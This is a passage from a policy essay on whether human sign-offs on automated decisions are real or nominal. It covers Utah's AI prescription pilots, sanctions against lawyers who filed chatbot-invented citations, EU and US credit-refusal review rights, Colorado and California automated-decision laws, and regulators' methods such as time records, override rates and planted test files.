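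The Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes medical AI, attributes most of the resistance to doctors' fears for their income. Doctors and Doctronic both have a financial interest in the outcome, but we can't judge from their motives whether software can safely renew blood thinners.

Utah can waive only its own rules. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Doctronic's software is a device under the agency's guidance. Doctronic says the software practises medicine, which states regulate. In July 2026 an FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot, but the FDA has indicated that it will mostly not intervene.

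If that continues, the device regulator will not oversee the software because it resembles a doctor, and nobody will have licensed it as one either. The FDA held the eye-screening system IDx-DR to a much stricter standard.

### From refills to first prescriptions

Seven months after its launch, the refill pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare. The pilot's initial term was due to end in October 2026, and the state says any continuation requires a new decision. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, but the contract requires physicians to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients in that phase.

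Utah went further that autumn and let a company called Nolla Health use AI to issue first prescriptions, for acne. Adults can get creams and other topical treatments through an app, but no pills, and the software must turn away severe cases and pregnant patients. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of review, which follow the same pattern as Doctronic's original contract:

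| Physicians' review | Doctronic's refills | Nolla's acne treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Every prescription, before release | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every prescription, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | 500 patients, with daily reviews |
| A sample, afterwards | 5–10%, monthly | A sample, weekly |

The rules in the state's own description of acne and similar pilots are stricter in places. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. Before a pilot can advance, physicians and the software must agree at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, with no missed safety stops. Nolla already reports that clinicians agree with more than 96% of its recommendations, so the 95% benchmark may be easy to meet. But the software chooses from a fixed list of mild treatments, and a wrong acne cream usually does less harm than a wrong blood thinner.

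Other states could follow. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and that lawmakers in states including Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many of these bills use a template from the Cicero Institute. Doctronic has also talked to regulators in Arizona, which now requires a medical director to review every insurance denial on medical grounds. A state could reasonably allow AI to refill prescriptions while requiring human review of denials, since the two decisions pose different risks to patients.

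### What a doctor's minute costs

*The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, reports that Doctronic charges patients $4 for a renewal. If a physician costs the company $150 an hour, a two-minute review costs $5, so the company loses money on every renewal a physician reviews. If physicians check only one renewal in ten, the average review cost falls to 50 cents per renewal. Nolla's service, which starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*), probably depends on the same reduction in review. Both companies will therefore press to leave the first phase, and the state will have to be willing to refuse.

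Refills would still be affordable if physicians kept reviewing them. A renewal might cost $10, far below the $39 that Doctronic's proposal lists for a video visit with a doctor. For a patient who would otherwise run out of blood pressure pills, that price and a short wait could be worth it. It is not yet clear whether the review is worth the extra $6, because nobody has measured how many of the renewals that physicians held up would have caused harm. The state could find out by following those patients, ideally before it ends the review.

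The law required insurers to have doctors sign denials, so the pressure to cut costs fell on the time doctors spent reviewing each claim. At $150 an hour, ten-minute reviews of Cigna's 300,000 claims would have cost $7.5 million, while the much shorter reviews its doctors reportedly did would have cost $15,000. With savings that large, no sign-off rule will preserve careful review unless someone measures the reviews or makes wrongful denials expensive.

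Utah's waivers have the advantage of transparency. Anyone can read in the contracts how much review is left, and the state publishes how often physicians disagree with the software. But a waiver for one company means that companies no longer face the same minimum requirement. A rival without a waiver must still pay a doctor for every refill, so it has good reason to ask for the same terms, or lighter ones. In *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, the State of Utah asked board members to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

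## Lawyers' signatures and lenders' reviews

When a lawyer signs a court filing, the other side pays someone to look for mistakes in it, a check that a doctor's signature on an insurance denial rarely faces. The signature rule also makes someone answer for every document. In the EU, refused borrowers have had a right since 20 November 2026 to have a person review the decision, but only on request, so the right costs the lender nothing until an applicant uses it.

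### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign each paper filed in a civil case in US federal court, or the party to sign if they have no lawyer, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*. Whoever files the paper certifies that, to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it. If they made no such inquiry, the judge can penalise them and, in most cases, their firm.

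Rule 11 doesn't mention software, but a lawyer who signs a court paper has the same duty to inquire into it whether a junior colleague or a chatbot wrote the draft. The duty doesn't guarantee that lawyers will inquire, though. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, observes that lawyers often sign court papers without considering what the signature means.

In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national lawyers' organisation, issued Formal Opinion 512 on how existing ethics rules apply to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand the tools they use, protect clients' secrets and check the output, and managers must set clear policies on AI. The opinion is only guidance, and the amount of checking it requires depends on the tool and the task.

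Its advice on fees matters more for competition. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for time spent checking an AI draft, but not for the hours the software saved. Suppose a brief that used to take ten hours now takes one hour to draft with AI and two to check. At $300 an hour, the bill falls from $3,000 to $900, but $600 of that pays for the checking. A lender can't bill an applicant for reviewing her file, so it has a stronger reason to cut the review. Lawyers who charge fixed fees are in the same position.

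State laws also bar people without a licence from practising law for others, so a software company can't sign a customer's brief. These laws don't stop the customer from writing one with a chatbot and signing it personally. The customer makes the same certification as a lawyer but has no licence to lose and usually has much less practice checking citations.

### From a false citation to a penalty

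In the best-known AI sanctions case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had sued too late.

Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so Schwartz did the work and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed it. Schwartz looked for precedents with ChatGPT, which invented several. LoDuca looked up none of them before signing. "I was basically looking for a flow," LoDuca later testified, according to the findings of Castel, the judge in *Mata v. Avianca*. The case then went as follows:

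1. On 1 March 2023, LoDuca filed the brief.
2. On 15 March, Avianca's lawyers replied that they couldn't find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it.
3. On 11 and 12 April, after his own search had failed, Castel ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. LoDuca obtained more time by falsely claiming to be on vacation.
4. On 25 April, LoDuca signed an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with excerpts from the invented decisions attached.
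5. On 4 May, Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions. Schwartz admitted on 25 May that the cases came from ChatGPT.
6. On 22 June, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm together. They also had to write to Mata and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions.

LoDuca had the licence and the authority to stop the filing, and nothing in the findings suggests that he lacked the time. He trusted a colleague of more than 25 years, whose office was twenty feet away, and asked no questions. He reviewed the filing in name only, but Avianca's lawyers exposed its errors within two weeks. The French Uber drivers had no comparable party looking for errors on their behalf, and they waited six years for a regulator to act on their complaint.

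However, Castel punished the lawyers largely for what they did afterwards. He wrote that the record would look "quite different" if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's reply. In the federal circuit where he sits, a judge who considers sanctions without a request from the other side must find bad faith, not just carelessness. If the opponent asks for sanctions, unreasonable conduct is enough, but the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. A lawyer who signs without checking the citations can therefore often escape a penalty by admitting the mistake quickly.

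The sum was also small. Judge Castel aimed only to deter similar conduct, and Steptoe's *Judge Castel Sanctions Lawyers Who Submitted Fake Cases Generated by ChatGPT* reports that he considered the publicity a reason not to impose a harsher sanction.

### What courts impose now

Courts still treat candour as a reason for leniency. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware let a lawyer off with a warning because the lawyer quickly disclosed errors in unchecked AI text. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, describes several harsher outcomes.

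| Case | What the lawyers did about the errors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill* (Colorado, 2023) | Found them before a hearing, kept quiet and falsely blamed an intern | Suspension, with 90 days served |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026) | Was not forthcoming with the court | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026) | Tried to correct them without disclosing the use of AI | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court |

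*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware state case that shows how the errors have changed. The cited cases were real this time, but the brief included invented quotations from them and false descriptions of what they had decided. The partner who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. When the opponents objected, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions.

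Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, held that a lawyer can't hand the duty to check over to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. She ordered the partner to state who had typed the prompts, who had checked the citations and with what tools. Few lenders have had to answer such precise questions about refusing a loan. In November 2026 the partner had to pay $2,500 personally, Brinsa reports, but the court spared the firm. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, though the training evidently hadn't worked on the partner, who was in charge of AI there.

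Some penalties are much larger. The highest Vaquill found in a US case involving a lawyer was $110,204, including the other side's fees. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer whose false citations also ended the case. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) quotes an expert who believes that sum is the highest in Canada.

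### Have sanctions reduced the errors?

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which courts found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI invented. It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025). By late November 2026 it had 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

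Vaquill counted the American entries that involve lawyers and found 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. The fame of the Mata case did not prevent this steep rise. But many more lawyers were using AI by 2025, so the share of AI-assisted filings with invented cases may have fallen even as their number grew. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that the count includes only people whom a court caught and wrote about.

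The number of cases has recently begun to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November he had logged only 117 for the fourth quarter, though he may still find more. Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better AI tools for the decline.

A comparison of lawyers with people who represent themselves supports that explanation. If fear of sanctions were the main cause, lawyers' share of the cases should be shrinking, because only they can lose a licence. At the start of June 2026, lawyers accounted for about 40% of 1,058 American cases, according to UNC Law Library. By October they were involved in 587 of 1,492, so they made up roughly 38% of the cases added in between, almost the same share as before. The test is crude, since the 40% is rounded and the two groups may use different tools, but it provides no evidence that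 sanctions have made lawyers much more careful than people who represent themselves.

The fines are probably too low on their own to make lawyers check their citations. Suppose a brief has 20 citations and a lawyer on a fixed fee needs an hour, worth $300, to check them. In the American cases where a court ordered a lawyer to pay, the median payment was $3,000. A lawyer who cared only about that payment would skip the check if the chance of having to pay was below 10%. As the software improves, that chance falls, and checking looks more like a waste of time. Most of the deterrence must therefore come from suspension, lost clients and embarrassment.

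The errors that remain as software improves may also take longer to find. Anyone can check in a minute whether a case exists, but someone has to read a real case to tell whether it supports an argument. Products made for lawyers make these errors too. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found invented or misleading material in 17% to 33% of answers from legal research tools, although current tools are probably better.

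Some courts have responded by asking for a second certification. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules to require that filings include a verification that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a certification rule for AI and declined to adopt one. If lawyers sign the first certification without thinking, they may well do the same with the second, though a sentence specifically about citations could at least remind them to check.

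Still, besides assigning blame, sanctions give opponents and judges a way to respond when they find invented law, and so far courts have mostly kept it from spreading. By June 2026, only one other court had cited the most famous fake decision in the Mata case, and it did so while disciplining a lawyer. The blame also usually falls on someone who could have prevented the error, because a lawyer, unlike the safety driver in Uber's test car, can look up a case before filing.

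Lawyers who sign late in the process are the exceptions. In one Delaware federal case, described in Law360 Pulse's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. The leniency seems fair, but it also means a signature can come from someone who had no time to review the document.

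### An AI law firm and its human approvals

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised a firm called Garfield.Law. Its only service is an AI assistant that helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. Other law firms can offer the assistant under their own names.

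The approval took eight months, the Law Gazette reports. The regulator required the following:

- The client must approve every step before the system takes it.
- The system may not propose case law.
- The firm must supervise and monitor the system, with closer oversight of claims in the launch phase.
- Named solicitors answer for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

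The client, not a lawyer, must therefore approve each step. A builder owed £4,000 can confirm the amount and the invoice date better than a solicitor can. But the builder is unlikely to notice that a letter misstates a legal deadline, and presumably came to Garfield because a solicitor cost too much. Client approval keeps the client in control and catches factual mistakes, while the solicitors' liability is meant to cover legal mistakes.

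These solicitors are responsible for the system's output whether or not they have read a particular letter, so the firm can reduce individual checks after the launch and clients will still have someone to hold responsible. The firm has a strong reason to do this, because if a letter brought in £5 and a solicitor's time cost £100 an hour, three minutes of review would use up the whole fee. Utah's prescription pilot also began with closer review, but its published contract gave the number of cases in each phase.

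The ban on case law is the most useful condition, because it removes the best-known source of errors and doesn't rely on anyone to catch them. It works here because most debt claims depend on whether someone delivered the goods and sent the bill. Garfield also gives no advice on whether a claim is likely to succeed, according to Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*. A firm that argued complicated appeals could hardly work under the same conditions. The SRA expects many more AI-driven firms, and their competitors will probably ask for the same terms as Garfield.

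### American lenders owe reasons but no reviewer

American credit law has no equivalent of the lawyer's signature. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, let software refuse an applicant without human involvement. The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must also give the main reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days.

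The reasons must be specific. The lender can't just tell the woman who wanted a car loan that she fell short of its minimum score. It might have to tell her that her file shows a missed payment and that she has been in her job only a short time. If it relied on a credit report, another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to name the agency that supplied the report. She can then get a free copy and dispute any errors, which the agency must generally investigate within 30 days.

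Suppose the missed payment belongs to another woman with the same name. The applicant finds the mistake because of the notice, the agency deletes it, and she applies again. She has lost a month or two, but the reasons in the notice let her get the error corrected without a reviewer at the lender.

If the missed payment really was hers, from a month she spent in hospital, both the report and the notice are accurate. She can phone the lender and explain, and it may reconsider, but neither law requires anyone to listen. If the lender had given no reasons, she could have sued for her losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. But if it correctly states a bad reason, she has no such claim unless the refusal was also discriminatory.

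The first kind of mistake is common enough to matter. In a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study, 1,001 people checked their credit reports. About a quarter found an error that might affect their scores, and about one in twenty had errors serious enough to make products such as car loans more expensive. The participants had help reading their reports, but a refused borrower has to find the error alone.

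### Review on request in the EU

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, 2023/2225, would help the woman in both situations. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, including ordinary car loans. If a lender refuses her after an assessment that involved automated processing, it must tell her so without delay. It must also tell her that she can ask for a human assessment and how she can contest the decision. If she asks for one, the lender must explain the assessment, let her give her point of view, and review the assessment and the decision.

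She can therefore tell the reviewer about both the hospital and the other woman's debt. The reviewer may still refuse her, and the directive sets no minimum time for the review.

The right applies whenever software takes part in assessing the applicant, even if the decision isn't "solely" automated. A lender can try to avoid its duties under GDPR Article 22 by having an employee glance at each file for twenty seconds, but the applicant would still have this right under the directive. The lawmakers therefore removed the main incentive to employ a nominal reviewer before the decision, though a lender could still employ one afterwards.

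National governments had until 20 November 2025 to adopt the rules and had to apply them a year later. France adopted its version by ordinance in September 2025. An EU directive doesn't directly bind private companies, so in a country that is late, the woman can't enforce the new right against her bank and has to rely on the GDPR. The AI Act's separate duties for credit-scoring software don't start until December 2027.

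The explanation is useful only if she can understand it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how the assessment had worked. In February 2025 the CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be an adequate explanation. The customer had to be able to understand which personal data the assessment had used and how. The court suggested it might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result.

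For the refused borrower, that could mean learning that she scored 580, that she needed 600, and that she would have scored 615 without the missed payment. This is more useful than the American notice, which identifies the missed payment but needn't show whether it caused the refusal. If the payment lowered her score by only five points, disputing it would waste her time. The judgment goes further than SCHUFA, the earlier ruling on credit scores, which did not decide what a good explanation contains. But it concerned the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, and courts have yet to settle whether explanations under the directive must be as detailed.

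### How many people would ask

The directive's right is about two weeks old, so there are no results yet. The GDPR has given some borrowers a similar right since 2018, but it doesn't require lenders to publish how many people ask for a review or how many refusals they reverse. This is a serious gap because, without those figures, a right that almost nobody uses could be hard to distinguish from one that corrects thousands of decisions.

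The nearest figures on how often people appeal refusals come from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage patients appealed about 12% of denials and usually won, while the plaintiffs in the lawsuit over nH Predict put the appeal rate at only 0.2%. Refused borrowers may be less likely to appeal than patients, since they can often try another lender.

Suppose a lender receives 5,000 applications a day and refuses 1,500 of them. If 12% of the refused applicants ask for a review, four reviewers could spend ten minutes on each of the 180 files. If 0.2% ask, there are three files, which take half an hour in total. If a person had to review and sign every refusal, the lender would need 32 reviewers working at the same speed.

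The lender would save far less by rushing the reviews that applicants request. If each review took twenty seconds, it could dismiss 30 of the 32 reviewers who sign refusals, but only three of the four who answer requests. An applicant who asked for a review has given reasons and is waiting for an answer, so she is more likely to notice a careless one. Boilerplate answers can also lead to a fine, as they did in Hamburg.

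### Which design better withstands cost pressure

For decisions that companies make by the thousand, review on request should withstand cost pressure better, mainly because it costs much less. This conclusion is based on arithmetic and insurers' behaviour, since nobody has yet observed lenders under the new directive. Cigna's doctors also had licences to lose, yet they reportedly signed denials in about a second each when no opponent or judge was there to question them.

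Signatures have worked better in court because someone else checks the work. The opponent has a reason to look for errors, the citation is either right or wrong, and the judge can impose a penalty within months. Hourly fees also help. But lawyers such as LoDuca signed without checking the cases they cited, so the legal evidence supports combining liability with independent checks and offers little support for a signature alone. A lender's refusals meet none of these conditions unless the law creates them, for example by requiring an auditor to reopen a random sample of signed files.

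But review on request survives partly because it does less. Suppose 150 of the lender's 1,500 refusals are wrong. If 12% of those 150 applicants ask for a review and the reviewers correct 80% of the mistakes they see, about 14 people get their loans and 136 don't. Reviewers who read every refusal properly would help 45 people even if they caught only 30% of the errors. A legislator who could ensure that reviewers read properly might reasonably prefer that rule, despite the cost and the correct refusals it would overturn.

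A lender under the directive can still save money by discouraging requests for human review. It could put the notice at the bottom of a long email, or send applicants through several web pages before they reach a form. Refused borrowers would give up, and the lender could truthfully report that it reviews every request. This is at least easier to police than rushed reviews, because an inspector can apply for a loan, get refused and see how long it takes to reach a person.

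## Can a regulator tell real review from a signature?

A regulator can count a lender's reviewers far more easily than it can tell whether they read the files, and this largely determines what a fine can achieve.

### What a fine buys

Suppose a law requires a person to review every decision. A real review costs the firm €4, a nominal click on "approve" costs €0.20, and no review costs nothing. The regulator detects missing reviews half the time but nominal ones only 2% of the time. If the fine is F for each decision, the firm can expect to pay:

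- 0.5 × F with no review
- €0.20 + 0.02 × F with nominal review
- €4 with real review

The click becomes cheaper than no review when 0.5 × F exceeds €0.20 + 0.02 × F, which happens when the fine is above about €0.42. Real review becomes cheaper than the click only when €0.20 + 0.02 × F exceeds €4, which requires a fine above €190.

| Fine per decision | No review | Nominal review | Real review | Cheapest choice |
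|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0.30 | €0.15 | €0.21 | €4 | No review |
| €10 | €5 | €0.40 | €4 | Nominal review |
| €100 | €50 | €2.20 | €4 | Nominal review |
| €200 | €100 | €4.20 | €4 | Real review |

Moderate enforcement therefore leads firms to add signatures without adding real review. If a regulator raised the fine from €0.30 to €100, every firm would hire reviewers and the statistics would show full compliance, but nobody would read any more files than before.

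A lender with 5,000 applications a day makes 1.25 million decisions in 250 working days, so a fine of €190 per decision would total €237.5 million a year. The Dutch regulator fined Uber more than three times as much, but for having no reviewers. A court may well find the lender's fine disproportionate if its reviewers were merely hasty.

The alternative is to detect more nominal review. If regulators caught 20% of it, a fine above €19 would be enough. They would also have to avoid penalizing careful firms. If the same method wrongly penalized 10% of real reviews, the fine would have to exceed €38, and if it penalized real and nominal reviews equally often, no fine would work. Catching more firms that have no reviewers doesn't lower the €190 threshold.

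### Colorado reverses the burden of proof

Colorado's new law on automated decisions, Senate Bill 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies when software "materially influences" an important decision about a person, such as whether to hire or lend. This means the software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, according to the definition quoted in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). A company that refuses someone must explain the software's role within 30 days. It must also offer human review on request, as far as is commercially reasonable.

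As with GDPR Article 22, a company can avoid these duties if a person really made the decision, but in Colorado the company has to prove it. The state's attorney general adopted rules on this in November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes them at length. The rules presume that a score, rank or recommendation from software influenced the decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding.

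In a hiring example from the rules, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who simply hires the highest-scoring candidate can't rebut it.

An employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial information other than the score. It can also show that this person had the necessary expertise, authority and time. The EU AI Act does not list time among the things overseers need, and neither of the two standards that Colorado proposed in August mentioned it.

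Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to an October draft that presumed influence when the decision matched the output. The rule would also catch a reviewer who reached the same answer independently, Crenshaw argued, so it "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it." The objection is fair in that agreement is weak evidence of influence. If a reviewer and a program are each right about 90% of the time on yes-or-no decisions, they must agree at least 80% of the time, even if neither sees the other's answer. But a presumption isn't a penalty, and a careful reviewer can rebut it with notes. The rule's real drawback is that careful firms must keep those notes too.

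One of the two standards in the August proposal also included a more demanding kind of evidence, a judgment that the decision-maker recorded before seeing the software's output. Timestamps can show whether the judgment came first. The October draft followed the other standard, which probably relieved employers, since deciding first takes as long as doing the work without software.

California's privacy rules, which also start in January, use similar criteria without Colorado's presumption. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the rules don't cover a system if a human reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) cited California's narrower scope when it asked Colorado to narrow its own.

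### Staying outside the Colorado law

Law and the Workplace (2026), a law firm's blog, advises employers to consider changing their tools so that they don't "materially influence" decisions. Some changes would do what legislators want, such as hiding scores from recruiters until they have read the CVs. Others would only make the influence less visible. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* exempts tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review of administrative processing. A program that summarises CVs without scoring them can still favour some applicants by leaving out others' strengths.

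The financial trade group SIFMA (2026) wanted a similar allowance for software that selects applications or transactions for human review. The allowance is reasonable for files that a person then reads, but it would leave a serious gap if it also covered people whose files the software never passed on.

The rules are stricter about who carries out a review when someone requests one. Under the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the reviewer should, where feasible, be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate. Senior managers may not steer the reviewer, and the company must record who reviewed the case, when, with what evidence and for what reasons. Staney reports that the adopted rules forbid AI from assisting in the review and give the company 45 days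 to finish it.

But the draft also contained an example that would allow very thin review. In it, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer need only check that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off. By that standard, a review of the woman's refused car loan could end without anyone asking why she had missed a payment.

The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Even with a 2% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $400, far more than a careful review costs. However, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, notes that companies get 60 days to correct a violation deemed curable. A company that can fix the problem after it is caught and pay nothing has little to lose by waiting.

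Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Crenshaw quotes the office as saying it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Staney reports that enforcement is also on hold until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. For now, the expected penalty for nominal review in Colorado is close to zero.

### California requires a second source

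California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, covers dismissal and discipline. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If it relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the output with other information. The employer may not use an output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

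SmarterArticles uses Amazon to illustrate the problem. In a 2018 letter, a company lawyer wrote that Amazon's system generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without input from supervisors. Amazon denied that it fired anyone automatically and said that supervisors could override the system. Its Baltimore warehouse, with about 2,500 full-time staff, dismissed roughly 300 of them for inefficiency in just over a year. A regulator would need to know how many dismissals supervisors had stopped to judge Amazon's defence.

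A California legislative analysis of an earlier version of the bill lists information that can corroborate a system's output, including managers' evaluations, personnel files, the worker's own work and interviews with witnesses. A regulator can check for corroboration more easily than for "meaningful" review, because a file either contains a second source or doesn't. But the second source may repeat the first. Suppose a tracking system records that a worker was idle for 50 minutes, and a supervisor who has seen the same figures writes that the worker is slow. The two records agree, but neither mentions that the worker's scanner was broken. A reviewer asked to corroborate an output is also more likely to look for support than for a reason to doubt it.

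The penalty is at most $500 per violation. Suppose a proper check takes two hours and costs $100, while signing a form costs $5. With the detection rates used above, an employer that skips the check can expect to pay $250, and one that only signs can expect to pay $15, including the cost of signing. A proper check is cheaper than only signing if the state catches more than 19% of forms signed without one. Employers also have other reasons to check, since a good worker is expensive to replace.

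The state may catch more than 2%, because people who lose their jobs know it and often have unions to help them. The state's labour federation sponsored the bill, according to the office of its author, Sen. McNerney. The employer must also tell the worker afterwards that it relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the output, and the worker can ask for a description of the data. But workers can't sue under the act, so they depend on the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor to take up their complaints. An employer can also avoid both the corroboration and the notice by claiming that the software was only one factor. A presumption like Colorado's would make that claim harder to sustain.

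### Platform workers in the EU

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 protects people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Under Article 10, a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. This is a true review mandate for individual decisions, and an employer can't escape it by arguing that a decision wasn't "solely" automated. But a person who clicks "suspend" every time the software recommends it could still count as taking the decision.

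Other parts of the directive make that kind of clicking easier to detect. The platform must give written reasons by the day a suspension takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. If 300 drivers compare their letters and find the same paragraph in each, they have some evidence that nobody considered their cases individually.

The people who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and the directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers, with the workers' representatives taking part. The representatives can bring in an expert, and the platform pays for the expert if it has more than 250 workers in the country. Involving the representatives may help detect nominal review more than the rules on individual decisions do, because it gives access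 to people with a strong motive to find it.

### What time records can prove

Time per case is the simplest evidence. When Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each denial, the time alone showed that they hadn't read the patients' files. A long time proves much less, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. If the law set a minimum of five minutes, a company could disable the "approve" button for five minutes while its staff worked on something else.

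Payroll records are harder to manipulate than screen timers. If four reviewers each work eight hours, they have 115,200 seconds in total, so if they approve 5,000 files in that time, they can't have averaged more than about 23 seconds per file, whatever the timestamps show. An inspector could do this calculation from staff numbers alone. It would catch the cheapest kind of nominal review, but would miss a company that employed 105 reviewers and gave them other work as well.

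Written reasons are now much weaker evidence that a person reviewed the file. Writing a specific paragraph about a file used to require reading it, but a language model can now write 5,000 different paragraphs for very little money. Colorado's ban on AI assistance applies to the review itself, and an inspector would struggle to tell whether a person or a model wrote the justification. Notes of a phone call to the applicant are better evidence, because the inspector can ask the applicant whether the call took place.

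### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

The override rate depends on the software as well as the reviewers. Compare two companies that each make 1,000 decisions:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the software | 10 | 100 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 6 | 10 |
| Correct decisions they wrongly overturn | 5 | 1 |
| Override rate | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Errors that remain uncorrected | 4 | 90 |

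A and B have the same override rate, but A's reviewers catch 60% of the errors and B's catch 10%. A regulator that looked only at overrides couldn't tell A from B. If it required an override rate of at least 2%, it would punish both, and A could comply only by overturning decisions its reviewers believed were right.

A target would also be easy to meet dishonestly. Suppose the software makes 20 errors in every 1,000 decisions, and reviewers overturn 2% of decisions at random. On average, they would correct fewer than one error and reverse almost 20 correct decisions. Reviewers could also make changes that hardly matter, such as moving an applicant from 412th place to 409th. The Colorado draft treated a full reversal as a sign that a review had been meaningful, which gives companies a small reason to reverse a few decisions just to have them on record.

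The override rate is much more useful when the regulator also knows the error rate. If independent experts re-examine a random sample of files and find that the software is wrong 2% of the time, reviewers who overturned none of the last 10,000 decisions probably let about 200 errors through. That is strong evidence that the review isn't real, but the test works only for decisions with a right answer that the experts can find.

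### Test files

A regulator could also plant errors in the files, as employers can do to train reviewers. Suppose it adds 20 applications with obvious mistakes to a lender's queue, such as a debt that belongs to someone with a different date of birth. Suppose also that reviewers who read the files catch half of these mistakes, and reviewers who click through catch 5%. If the lender must catch at least four to pass, reviewers who click through have about a 2% chance of passing, while careful ones almost never fail.

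If the regulator tested a fifth of lenders each year, it would catch nearly 20% of those with nominal review. This would lower the necessary fine in the calculation at the start from €190 to about €19. But the regulator needs to adjust the test to how hard the planted errors are to spot. Reviewers who read every file but catch only 30% of the errors would fail about one test in nine, so the regulator should test them on more files before it punishes anyone.

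Companies would try to recognise the test files, and invented applicants are easy to spot if they have no credit history. The regulator would have to get credit agencies to create records for them, or use altered copies of real files instead. It should also plant correct decisions, in case a lender tells its reviewers to overturn every decision when it expects a test. Even a perfect test would measure only whether reviewers notice mistakes in a file, not whether they would listen to the applicant.

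### Authority and pay

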